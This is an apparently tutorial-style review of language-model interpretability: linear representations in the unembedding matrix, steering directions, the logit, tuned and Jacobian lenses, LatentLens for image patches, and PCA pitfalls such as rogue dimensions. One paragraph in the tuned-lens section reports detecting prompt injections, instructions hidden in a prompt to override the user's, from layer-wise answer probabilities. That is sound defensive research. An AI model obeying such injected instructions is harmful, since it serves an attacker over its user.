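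Each difference between two rows of W_U compares only two tokens. A single direction can read a concept such as gender only if the differences for "queen" and "king", "woman" and "man", and other such pairs point the same way. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) define a concept as having an unembedding representation if the row differences for all its word pairs are positive multiples of one vector, γ. They prove that for any such pair, the log odds of the second word over the first are α·(γ·λ), where λ is the vector that W_U multiplies at the end of the model and α is a positive number that depends on the pair. The same direction therefore predicts the choice within every pair, and only the slope α differs between pairs.

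They tested this on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, including changes of gender, number, verb form and language. For each concept they averaged the differences between word pairs, leaving one pair out, and measured how well that pair's difference matched the average. The pairs matched much better than random pairs did for every concept except the relation between a thing and one of its parts. The match was never perfect, so the theorem applies to real models only approximately.

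Park, Choe and Veitch also used these directions as probes on text. A direction built from French words and their Spanish translations gave French passages from Wikipedia negative scores and Spanish ones positive scores, although they had not fitted it to any passages. The gender direction did not separate the two languages. This illustrates, in their view, the main advantage of row differences over trained probes, since a direction built from matched word pairs does not learn correlations between concepts in a training set. For example, if the French texts in a training set were mostly about men, a trained probe for French could also pick up on gender.

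### Reading directions and steering directions

The direction that reads a concept is generally not the best direction for changing it. Suppose (1, 0) reads gender and (1, 1) reads whether the next word has a capital letter. Adding the gender probe (1, 0) to an activation raises both scores by 1, which pushes the output from "king" towards "Queen". Adding (1, −1) raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the capitalisation score unchanged. This is the counterpart of the earlier example, where the best direction for reading "cat" differed from the direction that stored it.

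Park, Choe and Veitch prove the general version. They define a steering direction through pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", that change one concept and leave the others alone. Adding this direction raises the odds of the target concept without affecting the odds of any concept that can vary independently of it. Suitable pairs of prompts are hard to find, so they estimate the steering direction from W_U instead, as

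Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W,

where γ_W is the reading direction for the concept W, and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the rows of W_U over the vocabulary. The formula assumes that for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing the value of one concept (say, that it is French) reveals little about an independent one, such as whether it refers to a woman. It also involves a choice of scale for which they have no principled justification. In one example, LLaMA-2 completes "Long live the" with "king". Adding 0.1 times the gender steering direction made "Queen" the top word, and adding 0.2 times the direction made it "queen".

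Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, distinguish probes from displacements between activations by how each transforms under a change of coordinates. Replacing every activation h with Mh, where M is an invertible matrix, multiplies displacements by M, but a probe must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of M to give the same scores. Comparing the two as directions requires choosing how to measure angles. Rows of W_U are probes, while a difference in means is a displacement. PCA directions are also directions in activation space, but finding them requires a measure of length, because PCA ranks directions by variance.

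Folding the normalisation gains into W_U is one such change of coordinates. Suppose the first gain is 2 and the second is 1, a token's row is (0.5, 1), and a direction in the activations after the gains is (2, 1). The dot product is 2, and the cosine similarity, which measures alignment on a scale from −1 to 1, is 0.8. Folding changes the row to (1, 1), and the corresponding direction before the gains is also (1, 1). The dot product is still 2, but the cosine similarity is now 1. The reported similarity between a row of W_U and another direction may therefore depend on a software setting that doesn't change any prediction.

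In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that this mismatch makes adding a probe vector directly to an activation a type error. They propose adding it to the probability-weighted average of the output vectors instead, then finding the activation that produces the new average. They prove that, among all activations with a given probe score, this method reaches the one whose output distribution is closest to the original in KL divergence. In a sentence about what taxpayers pay "to build and", adding a verb-form probe directly to Gemma-3-4B's final activation moved much of the probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, whereas the new method moved it from "maintain" to "maintains".

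They point out that CLIP, a model that matches captions with pictures, uses a softmax of the same form. When CLIP picks a picture for a caption, the caption's vector can take the place of the activation, and the candidate pictures' vectors can take the place of W_U's rows. When it classifies a picture, the roles are reversed, and the vectors for "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" become the classifier's rows. A probe on CLIP's picture vectors could start from those rows, just as a probe on a language model's activations can start from W_U.

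All of these results about language models concern the last layer, and Park, Choe and Veitch leave intermediate layers to future work. Trained probes often work best at earlier layers. One study of truthfulness, refusal and several other traits, included in the survey by Lee and colleagues, found that probing and steering were most effective at layer 15 of 28.

Park, Choe and Veitch also found that the directions for unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular under their measure of angle, and they took this as support for the measure. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, argues that this near-perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. In ordinary geometry, two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of LLaMA-2 7B, have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.012, so small cosines are weak evidence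 that a model keeps concepts separate. This objection doesn't affect the result about row differences, which is algebra.

### What the full set of logits retains

The lens often gives a list of words with no apparent connection to the text. It is tempting to conclude that the readout has discarded whatever the activation contained, but the complete set of logits usually retains all of norm(h). Write y for norm(h) and z for the vector of logits, so that z = W_U·y. The matrix W_U has full column rank if none of its columns is a weighted sum of the others. In that case the equation can be solved for y:

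y = (W_UᵀW_U)⁻¹W_Uᵀz.

Now take any linear probe on y, with weights v. Substituting for y gives

v·y = c·z, where c = W_U(W_UᵀW_U)⁻¹v.

The same score is therefore a weighted sum of the logits, with one weight per token. In the toy model, a probe with weights (1, −2) gives the activation (0.2, 1.4) a score of −2.6. The logits are 0.6 and 4.2, and weighting them by 1/3 and −2/3 gives the same score. A suitable linear probe on all the logits can detect anything that a linear probe on the normalised activation can.

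Recovering the activation from the probabilities requires a slightly stronger condition. The differences between the rows must span the whole space, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* gives an equivalent condition, that the logarithm of the softmax denominator is strictly convex as a function of the activation. The formula that Park, Choe and Veitch use for steering directions requires the same condition, because otherwise the covariance matrix would have no inverse.

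The argument applies to norm(h), not h, so a probe that relies on an activation's original length has no equivalent on the logits. The argument can also fail when the vocabulary is small. Othello-GPT has only 60 tokens, and 60 logits can't determine an activation with more than 60 entries.

The full-rank argument also doesn't depend on anything W_U learned. A random matrix with 50,257 rows and 1,600 columns would almost certainly have full column rank too, and its outputs would retain just as much information. W_U differs in that its rows correspond to tokens, which helps only if the highest-scoring tokens are informative. The full-rank result therefore supports only the conclusion that an unreadable list of tokens is not evidence of information missing from the activation.

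### Top tokens and weakly read directions

In practice, people look at the tokens with the highest logits. A table of the top ten leaves out the other 50,247 of GPT-2's logits. If a feature of the text raises a few thousand logits by 0.1 each, the top ten may stay the same, but a probe on all the logits can add up the small changes.

Some directions in activation space have little effect on even the full set of logits. Singular value decomposition of W_U finds a set of perpendicular directions in activation space and gives each a singular value, which is how far the logit vector moves when the activation moves one unit along that direction. Suppose the row for "France" in the toy model were (0, 0.03) instead of (0, 3). W_U would still have full column rank, but changing the second entry of the normalised activation by 1 would change the "France" logit by only 0.03. Recovering the entry would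 mean dividing that logit by 0.03, which turns a rounding error of 0.01 in the logit into an error of about 0.33 in the entry.

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, measured these singular values in LLaMA-2. In the 13-billion-parameter version, one direction has a far larger value than the rest and closely tracks how common each token is. The other values decline slowly and drop off only at the end. Cancedda calls the 5% of directions with the smallest values "dark". These 256 of the model's 5,120 dimensions are the part of an activation most likely to have little effect on the lens's output.

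Cancedda's experiments suggest that LLaMA-2 uses the dark directions for an "attention sink". An attention head distributes a fixed total of attention over earlier tokens, even when none of them is relevant, and LLaMA-2 sends the surplus to a marker at the start of the text. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the MLP in layer 3 writes a very large and almost entirely dark vector at the marker's position, and this vector stays in the residual stream until the last few layers. Cancedda had expected a model to use the dark directions for information about the text as a whole, since it could store such information there with little effect on the next word.

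To test whether the model needs these signals, Cancedda filtered out parts of the residual stream and measured the effect on next-token prediction. Predictions were much worse without the dark directions. Cancedda then swapped the filtered parts between texts instead of removing them, which left the start marker unchanged because its vector is the same in every text. Disturbing the dark directions this way no longer made predictions sharply worse, but filtering only the start marker did.

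The model therefore depends on directions that barely affect the lens's output, but in LLaMA-2 these directions mainly manage attention rather than store a hidden description of the text. Many other directions were less important. Removing a quarter of all the directions after layer 12, while keeping the dark ones, raised the average prediction loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. Cancedda studied only LLaMA-2 models before instruction training, and notes that other models may handle surplus attention differently or not need a sink.

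## Correcting the lens for earlier layers: the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens became popular because it worked on GPT-2, but it did much worse on some later models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little useful information from GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Running the model's last layer before applying W_U helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues show that, even with this change, the top tokens for GPT-Neo-2.7B made little sense before layer 21. They also found poor predictions on BLOOM and OPT-125M, where the top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers.

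An input token at the top of the list may accurately reflect the activation, which contains the current word, but it isn't a prediction of the next word. The same formula can therefore show likely next words on GPT-2 and current words on BLOOM, which makes comparisons between models risky.

### Bias and drift

Even sensible readouts can have systematically biased probabilities. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging each token's probability over many positions, both for the lens at a given layer and for the model's final output. They then took the KL divergence between the two averages. On GPT-Neo-2.7B it was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens gives tokens about 16 times too little probability, on a geometric average weighted by the model's own probabilities, and 5 bits means 32 times. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which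 is 75 times larger, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure, a factor of about 1.005.

A bias of this size undermines the common reading of a lens table as a record of the model revising its prediction. Belrose and colleagues borrow an argument from betting that a rational forecaster's probabilities shouldn't move in a direction an onlooker can predict, because the forecaster could have made the change already. If the lens always underestimates the probability of "the" at layer 10, an onlooker knows that this probability will rise in later layers and could profit by betting against the lens. The rise then needn't reflect anything the model has computed about the text.

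Some of the bias may come from the constant corrections that later layers add and the lens leaves out. The covariance matrix of the activations, which records how each pair of entries varies together, also changes with depth. In Pythia 12B, two entries with very high variance appear at layer 4 and dominate this matrix. When those two are excluded, the matrix changes gradually, and it differs more between layers that are further apart. The covariance often changes sharply at the final layer, which is the layer W_U was trained to decode.

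A single huge entry can distort the readout through the normalisation alone. RMSNorm turns (0, 3, 4) into (0, 1.04, 1.39), but it turns (100, 3, 4) into (1.73, 0.05, 0.07). The last two entries are the same in both input vectors, but their effect on every logit is 20 times smaller in the second.

### The tuned lens

The matrix A and the constant vector c that the tuned lens fits at each layer form an affine map, which can correct for both shift and drift. At layer ℓ the lens computes

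softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + c_ℓ)).

*Tuned Lens*, FAR and EleutherAI's documentation for the accompanying software, explains that activations may rotate, shift or stretch from one layer to the next. The matrix A can undo a rotation or a stretch, and the vector c can undo a shift. In the toy model of "Paris" and "France", the middle activation was (1, 7) and the later layers added (6, −6). If they add the same vector on every prompt, the best correction leaves A as the identity matrix and sets c to (6, −6). The corrected activation is then (7, 1), and the tuned lens gives "Paris" a probability of 97%, as the model does.

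Training starts from the logit lens, with c at zero, and adjusts A and c to minimise the average KL(p ‖ q_ℓ) over many texts, where p is the model's final output and q_ℓ is the lens's output. The model stays frozen. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million in total, and a full set of lenses took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens across the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, Pythia and BLOOM families, and much lower bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B. On BLOOM 560M it outperformed the logit lens both with and without the model's real last layer, so training the lens and keeping that layer are separate improvements. A lens trained on one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked on nearby layers with little loss in performance. The loss was greater when the layers' covariance matrices were less similar (a rank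 correlation of −0.78), which supports the idea that drift is a large part of what the lens corrects.

The maps also keep working after the model is trained further. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general text, this lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna. On a set of chat conversations, they found no significant difference between the two lenses.

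### Learning from the model's output

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output probabilities, known as soft targets, rather than the actual next word, which is the usual target for a next-token probe. Suppose a middle activation contains the correct capital of a country, but the later layers lose it and the model outputs the wrong city. Training on the actual next word would reward a probe for finding the correct capital, while soft targets reward it for predicting the model's wrong answer. Belrose and colleagues chose soft targets so that training would not encourage the lens to learn more than the model has learned.

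If the model's probabilities were perfectly accurate, both kinds of training would produce the same best lens given unlimited data. With limited data, soft targets would still have an advantage, because each example includes a probability for every token instead of only a single token as the answer.

Because the tuned lens is trained on soft targets, it would produce plausible guesses in early layers even if the activations there contained nothing that an affine map could use to predict the output. It would then minimize its average loss by giving the same answer for every text, namely the average of all the model's predictions. The top tokens in that average are common ones such as "the" and the comma. The lens would also score well on the bias measure, which compares only averages.

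The tuned lens can recover useful information that the model's final output no longer shows, even though the lens is trained only to match that output. Belrose and colleagues gave models a series of worked examples with wrong answers, followed by a new question. On BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy under the tuned lens peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last.

They also used the tuned lens to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a prompt to override the user's. For each of nine multiple-choice tasks, they recorded the probability of every answer at every layer of Pythia 12B and ran a standard outlier detector on the results. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the detector separated injected from normal prompts perfectly with the tuned lens but scored 0.61 with the logit lens, where 0.5 is chance. A simpler method, which measured how unusual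 the middle layer's activations were without decoding them into tokens, also separated these prompts perfectly, and it matched or beat the tuned lens on most of the other tasks.

### The Jacobian lens

Researchers at Anthropic replaced the fitted map with a measured one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a small change to the activation h_ℓ at position t. The change alters the final activation at t, and also at later positions, because they can draw on position t through attention. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in entry i of the final activation per unit of change in entry j of h_ℓ. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the average

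J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

taken over positions t, over every position t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The readout is

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

If J is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. A multiple of the identity gives practically the same result, because the normalisation removes the activation's length.

The toy model shows how the J-lens differs from the tuned lens. If the later layers add (6, −6) to every activation, the rate of change of the final activation is the identity matrix, because constants disappear from derivatives. The J-lens then gives "France" 97%, like the logit lens, while the tuned lens gives "Paris" 97%. The J-lens can, however, correct for a rotation. In the thought experiment from *interpreting GPT*, a quarter turn changed the middle activation from (1, 7) to (−7, 1), and the later layers allowed for the turn. If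 they do this by reversing it, J is the reverse turn and recovers (1, 7). The J-lens can also correct for stretching, but it has no equivalent of the constant c.

Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over many prompts because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes a general tendency to make the model output a word with the particular use of that word in one context. The average is meant to keep only the general tendency, but it can also hide effects. If an activation direction raised the score for "Paris" in half of all contexts and lowered it equally in the other half, the average would be zero, and the lens would miss a direction that affected the score in every context. The Jacobian is also only a linear approximation, so it describes small changes better than large ones.

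Computing J requires no labels or training, but it takes one backward pass per entry of the final activation for each prompt. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues' main model, ten prompts were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding unspoken words. Results were similar when they took medians instead of means, or held attention patterns fixed while computing the derivatives. By default, they stopped one layer before the end for this model, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts.

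### Finding words the model does not write

*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, gives a small example of both lenses applied to Gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", and the unspoken word is "spider". The logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" among its top eight tokens only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21, ranks it first from layer 22 to 24, and then shows "legs" and "claws" at layer 25.

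Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on Sonnet 4.5, numbering layers from 0 to 100 by depth. On one prompt that requires several steps of recall, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it shows word fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onwards, and "Mars" appears only at lower ranks. On a prompt containing the sequence of a fluorescent protein, the J-lens gives related concepts, the logit lens gives mostly noise, and the tuned lens predicts the next letter of the sequence.

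To measure this, they built six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The sets covered multi-step recall, word association, translation between languages, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typing errors. For each prompt, they read each lens at one chosen position and counted the word as found if it was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. They then combined the results across a range of k values.

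The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on recall and association but large on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and found almost nothing on association and poetry. In those two sets, the chosen position holds a full stop or the end of a line, where the likely next token has little to do with the hidden word. In causal tests, J-lens directions also had larger effects than directions from the other two lenses.

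The ranking nearly reverses when the goal is to match the model's actual next-token probabilities, so no single score can rank the lenses. The tuned lens, which is trained to match these probabilities, is best at every depth. The J-lens is worst through most of the network, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength because they want to see the steps before the output.

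| Lens | Step added before the final normalisation | Source of that step | Finding unspoken words in Sonnet 4.5 | Matching its next-token output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | None | Second | Second through most layers |
| Tuned lens | Matrix A and constant c | Training on the model's output | Last | Best |
| Jacobian lens | Matrix J | Average derivative over prompts | Best | Last through most layers |

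The test of unspoken words counts a hit at any layer. This favours a readout that changes from layer to layer over the tuned lens, which tends to repeat its prediction of the output. All the hidden words were single tokens, so the test doesn't measure how any of the lenses handles phrases. It also counts a word only if it appears at the top of a lens's list. In Ni and Zou's experiment, the J-lens's large lead over the logit lens depended on a similar cut-off. Some of the J-lens's advantage may therefore come from ranking information higher that the logit lens also picks up.

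Neither the logit lens nor the J-lens gives meaningful readouts in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these layers may not yet represent concepts that could be put into words, or may represent them in a form that an average derivative can't translate, since they are furthest from the output. Their measurements don't show which explanation is correct. The J-lens's directions also span only a small part of the activation space in these layers, so its logits lose some of the information in the activation. The full set of logits from the logit lens retains all of it.

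### Early guesses, or the lens's own default

The tuned lens looks strongest in those early layers, where it predicts the output better than the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues traced this advantage to the constant c. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the directions the tuned lens uses for each token had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with those of the logit lens, so A had hardly changed from the identity. When they removed c, the two lenses gave almost identical readouts. They conclude that the tuned lens does not use the input at these depths. That conclusion goes slightly beyond the measurement, because h still enters the formula, but the results do show that the improvement comes from a vector that is the same for every text.

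The finding affects how to read *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026). The researchers applied the tuned lens to four models predicting the next word of Wikipedia passages. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common in the corpus, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, about 80% of these common tokens were no longer ranked first. The researchers conclude that models begin with statistical guesses, because early layers have little context, and refine those guesses later.

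A tuned lens would produce much the same pattern even if the first-layer activation contained no information it could use. It would show common tokens first, because they have the highest average probability in the model's output, and other tokens would replace most of them at later layers. The statistical guess would then come from the lens, which learned it from 66 million tokens of the model's output, rather than from the first-layer activation. The lens must have used some information from the activation, since up to a quarter of its first-layer guesses fell outside the ten most common tokens, but many of the other guesses could still be defaults it learned in training.

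Gupta and colleagues checked the lens for bias. They found that its average probability for each token matched that of the final layer, so it wasn't overrating common tokens. But a lens that gave the model's average output on every text would match perfectly too. The researchers also argue that if the training loss favoured common tokens, the effect would appear at every layer, and it appears only in early ones. However, the effect would also fade with depth if the lens defaulted to common tokens when it could use little of the information in the activations, because later activations contain more that it can use.

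In their most direct check, they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers. This is evidence against the lens having learned a separate default for each token. But c has one entry per dimension of the activation, far fewer than there are tokens, so it can't adjust each token independently. Cancedda found that one direction of W_U in LLaMA-2 closely tracks token frequency. If Pythia has a similar direction, training on the other common tokens would push c along it and raise "the" as well.

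Removing c would be the simplest way to distinguish the two accounts, but none of these checks does that. Researchers could also swap first-layer activations between unrelated texts and see whether the guesses change. Gurnee and colleagues tested a different and much larger model, so their result doesn't prove that Pythia's early guesses come from c. However, it does mean that a readout of common words is weak evidence that the guesses come from the model itself.

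The same concern applies to another result from Gupta and colleagues, that models settle on function words earlier than on content words. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, words such as "the" first became the tuned lens's top prediction at around layer 5 on average, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. A readout that predicts common words by default will get them right early, whatever the activation contains. That default can't as easily explain their results on names that span several tokens. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27 and the third at around layer 12, presumably because the earlier tokens make the last one easy to predict.

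Evidence that doesn't depend on the lens also supports their account of later layers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with options A to D and replaced the activation at one layer with an activation from a task whose answers are "positive" and "negative". The model still usually answered with a letter when the replacement was in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was in a later one. In three of the four models, this change happened at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked only valid options at the top. In the fourth, Llama3-8B, the lens ranked "neutral" near the top in the middle layers, although it wasn't an option.

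### A replication on GPT-2

An informal 2026 replication on GPT-2 small and medium found the J-lens worse than the logit lens almost everywhere. One measure was the median rank each lens gave to the model's own top next token over 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, with the remaining layer close to a tie. The J-lens also gave less probability to the five tokens further on in the text. The gap in the small model was 8 to 9 nats, which corresponds to probabilities thousands of times lower.

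The code passed two checks. Setting J to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the activations. But the two fits used only 30 and 150 sequences, while Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000. Both fits gave nearly the same result. Sample size alone may not explain the gap, since ten prompts were enough on Sonnet 4.5. The models are also tiny by current standards, at 124 million and 355 million parameters, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

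The J-lens's poor result on next-token recovery is consistent with the original paper, which also ranks it last on that task. Its result on the second measure is harder to dismiss, because the J-lens averages over effects on later positions and might have been expected to do well there. However, the replication didn't test whether the J-lens recovers the unspoken steps behind an answer, which aren't the same as the next few words of a text.

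It also shows that common tokens can easily distort a comparison, because a lens can score well on next-token rank by favoring them, without revealing anything specific to the prompt. The bias in GPT-2's final LayerNorm raises common tokens under both lenses. Subtracting its contribution worsened the logit lens's median rank at the earliest layer from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. In another test, keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in J made the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ever ranked first in its readouts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

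Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence when computing J improved the J-lens's average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the J-lens still did worse in the comparison. Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful gain from leaving out early positions on Sonnet 4.5. A procedure that is robust on one model may therefore need adjusting for another.

### Images inside a language model

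All these corrections still use W_U to describe an activation. A model that reads images can consist of an ordinary language model and an image encoder, joined by a small network that turns each patch of the picture into a vector the language model accepts in place of a word. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested whether the rows of W_U are a good choice for comparison with these vectors. They also regard the logit lens as a form of linear probing.

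Their method, LatentLens, compares an activation with other activations. They ran nearly three million image captions through the language model and stored activations for the words in them at eight layers. For an image patch, LatentLens searches across all eight layers for the stored activations with the highest cosine similarity to the patch's activation, and returns the words and captions they came from. A patch showing a church tower might return "clocks", from a caption about a stone tower with gold clocks.

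GPT-5 judged whether any of the top five words matched the patch or the picture, and its verdicts agreed substantially with human ones on 1,020 cases. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers tested, it found 68% of patches interpretable with LatentLens, 32% when activations were compared with the model's input embeddings, and 24% with the logit lens. The logit lens did much better in later layers, reaching 60 to 80% on models built from OLMo-7B. Krojer and colleagues also tried the tuned lens, but it didn't improve on the logit lens for image patches.

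One of their examples suggests why. For a patch showing the written word "couch", LatentLens returns "couch", while the logit lens returns "potato", a likely next word. The tuned lens's training rewards only better prediction of the next token, which doesn't help someone who wants to know what is in the patch. Depth may also matter. Image vectors at the input most resembled text activations from the middle of the language model, often from layers 8 to 16, so a map fitted to text at the same layer may be the wrong one for images.

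LatentLens needs about 26 gigabytes of stored activations per language model, although using 1% of the captions gave nearly the same result on three models (67% of patches interpretable, compared with 72%). Its descriptions can only come from the captions it stores. Krojer and colleagues also did not study whether the content it finds affects what the models later generate about an image.

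## What PCA directions are and what they show

Like LatentLens, PCA works from a collection of activations, but it returns directions instead of matching words. These directions can correspond to properties that have no single-token name, or to nothing a person would recognise.

### Computing the directions

Take n activations h_1, …, h_n from one layer. The first step is to centre them by subtracting their mean μ, so that x_i = h_i − μ. The second is to form the covariance matrix

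C = (1/n) Σ x_i x_iᵀ.

Its entry in row j and column k is the average product of entries j and k of the centred activations. For any direction v of length 1, the scores v·x_i have variance vᵀCv. The first PCA direction is the v with the largest variance, the second has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. These are the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C stretches without turning:

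C v_k = λ_k v_k.

The eigenvalue λ_k is the variance along v_k. The eigenvalues sum to the total variance, so direction k accounts for a share λ_k / Σλ_j of it.

The four activations (7, 5), (3, 1), (6, 2) and (4, 4) have mean (5, 3), and subtracting it gives (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The covariance matrix has 2.5 in both diagonal entries and 1.5 in the other two. Its eigenvectors are the PCA directions (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 4, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1, so the first direction accounts for 80% of the variance. The coordinate of an activation h along a direction v is v·(h − μ), where μ is the mean. This is the score w·h + b with w = v and b = −v·μ.

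Without centring, the first direction in this example would lie within about one degree of the mean, so it would describe the average activation rather than how the activations differ.

### What PCA leaves to the analyst

An analyst usually names a PCA direction by looking at which texts score highest and lowest along it, so the name is a hypothesis. The sign of the direction is arbitrary because the data has the same variance along v and −v. If two directions have equal eigenvalues, any rotation of the pair within their plane fits equally well. For example, when points are spread evenly around a circle, PCA identifies the plane but leaves the axes within it arbitrary.

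The directions PCA finds depend on the choice of texts. If every prompt is about a landmark, that property doesn't vary, so PCA can't find it. If a yes-or-no feature is present in a fraction p of the texts and moves activations by a distance D, it contributes a variance of p(1 − p)D². A feature present in half the texts contributes 0.25D², about 25 times as much as an equally strong feature present in 1% of them. The ranking of components therefore partly reflects how often the analyst included each kind of text.

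Rescaling the entries of the activations can also change the PCA directions and their shares of the variance. If the first entry of each activation in the example were ten times larger, the first PCA direction would be almost exactly (1, 0) and would account for 99.4% of the variance. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation, known as standardising, would restore the direction (1, 1)/√2 and the share of 80%. But standardising gives all entries equal weight, including those that hardly vary, even if their variation is noise. It also treats individual entries as meaningful, which they may not be.

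### Large variance and importance

A PCA direction with large variance makes a large difference to the activations. It does not follow mathematically that the direction matters for what the model does or for the meaning of the text, and both inferences fail on real models. The CS 221M slides label what PCA extracts "important features (shared structure)", and the reasoning behind such a label is that a direction with large variance probably matters in one of these ways.

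Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied versions of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet whose activations have 768 entries. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per entry, so they measured how much each entry contributed. In later layers, one to five entries dominated the sum. In the most extreme case, a single entry supplied more than 99% of the average similarity between random tokens in two layers of XLNet. In XLNet's final layer, the largest contributor had an average value of 180, while the other entries averaged about −0.08.

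When two vectors share a very large entry, their cosine similarity can hide differences in the other entries. For example, (100, 3, 4) and (100, −4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.998, but without the first entry, it is zero.

Timkey and van Schijndel call these entries rogue dimensions and found that a few of them largely determined which tokens looked alike. They removed the largest contributors and recomputed the similarities of the same token pairs. When they removed one entry in the final layer of XLNet, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original ones. When they removed three in the final layer of GPT-2, the new similarities explained 23%.

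To test whether the models depended on the same entries, they set each one to zero and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the entries that dominated similarity barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT, where removing a rogue dimension often affected predictions more than removing an ordinary one. The values of these entries depended heavily on whether a token was a full stop or the first token in the text.

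PCA centres the activations, so a constant value of 180 would have no effect on it. But rogue dimensions also have unusually high variance, which centring does not remove. One remedy that Timkey and van Schijndel tested relies on this high variance. It subtracts the mean and deletes the first seven PCA directions. They compared the resulting word similarities with human ratings. Deleting the top directions generally helped, but not in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2, and in GPT-2 no number of deleted directions made a significant difference. Standardising worked best. After it, the last layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, because the high-variance entries no longer hid the information about word meaning. Earlier research had concluded that this information fades towards the output.

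Researchers studying larger models later called such extreme values massive activations. The huge vector that Cancedda found at LLaMA-2's start marker is one example, and the two entries that dominated the covariance matrix of Pythia 12B are similar. Even a rare outlier can dominate a PCA. If one activation in 100 is displaced by 100 times the typical spread of the rest, it supplies about 99% of the total variance, and the first component does little more than separate it from the others. In LLaMA-2, the vector at the start marker is the same in every text, so leaving that token out of the dataset would remove the component without losing any information about what the texts say.

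### PCA directions and the singular vectors of W_U

The singular vectors of W_U, which Cancedda used to identify dark directions, are also a ranked list of perpendicular directions in activation space. They are the eigenvectors of

W_UᵀW_U = Σ w_t w_tᵀ,

a sum over the rows of W_U, with each token counted once however rare it is. PCA directions come from C, a sum over activations. The first list depends only on the model's weights and ranks directions by how strongly they affect the logits. The second changes with the choice of prompts and ranks directions by how much the activations vary.

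PCA and the singular values of W_U can rank directions in opposite orders. Suppose W_U's row for "Paris" is (3, 0), its row for "France" is (0, 0.03), and activations vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first entry and 10 in the second. PCA ranks the second entry first, with 99.99% of the variance, while W_U's largest singular value belongs to the first entry. Ignoring normalisation, both logits have the same standard deviation, 0.3, since 3 × 0.1 = 0.03 × 10. Finding the directions that make the logits vary most requires the logit covariance, W_U C W_Uᵀ, which depends on both W_U and the activation covariance C.

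### How much variance a few words explain

The J-lens gives each token a vector at every layer, just as W_U does at the last one. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested how much of an activation a few of these vectors could account for by approximating each activation as a sum of J-lens vectors with no negative coefficients. They stopped adding vectors when another one helped no more than one from a random set of the same size. In the middle layers, the median stopping point was around 25 vectors. Those vectors never explained more than 10% of the activation variance beyond what the random set explained.

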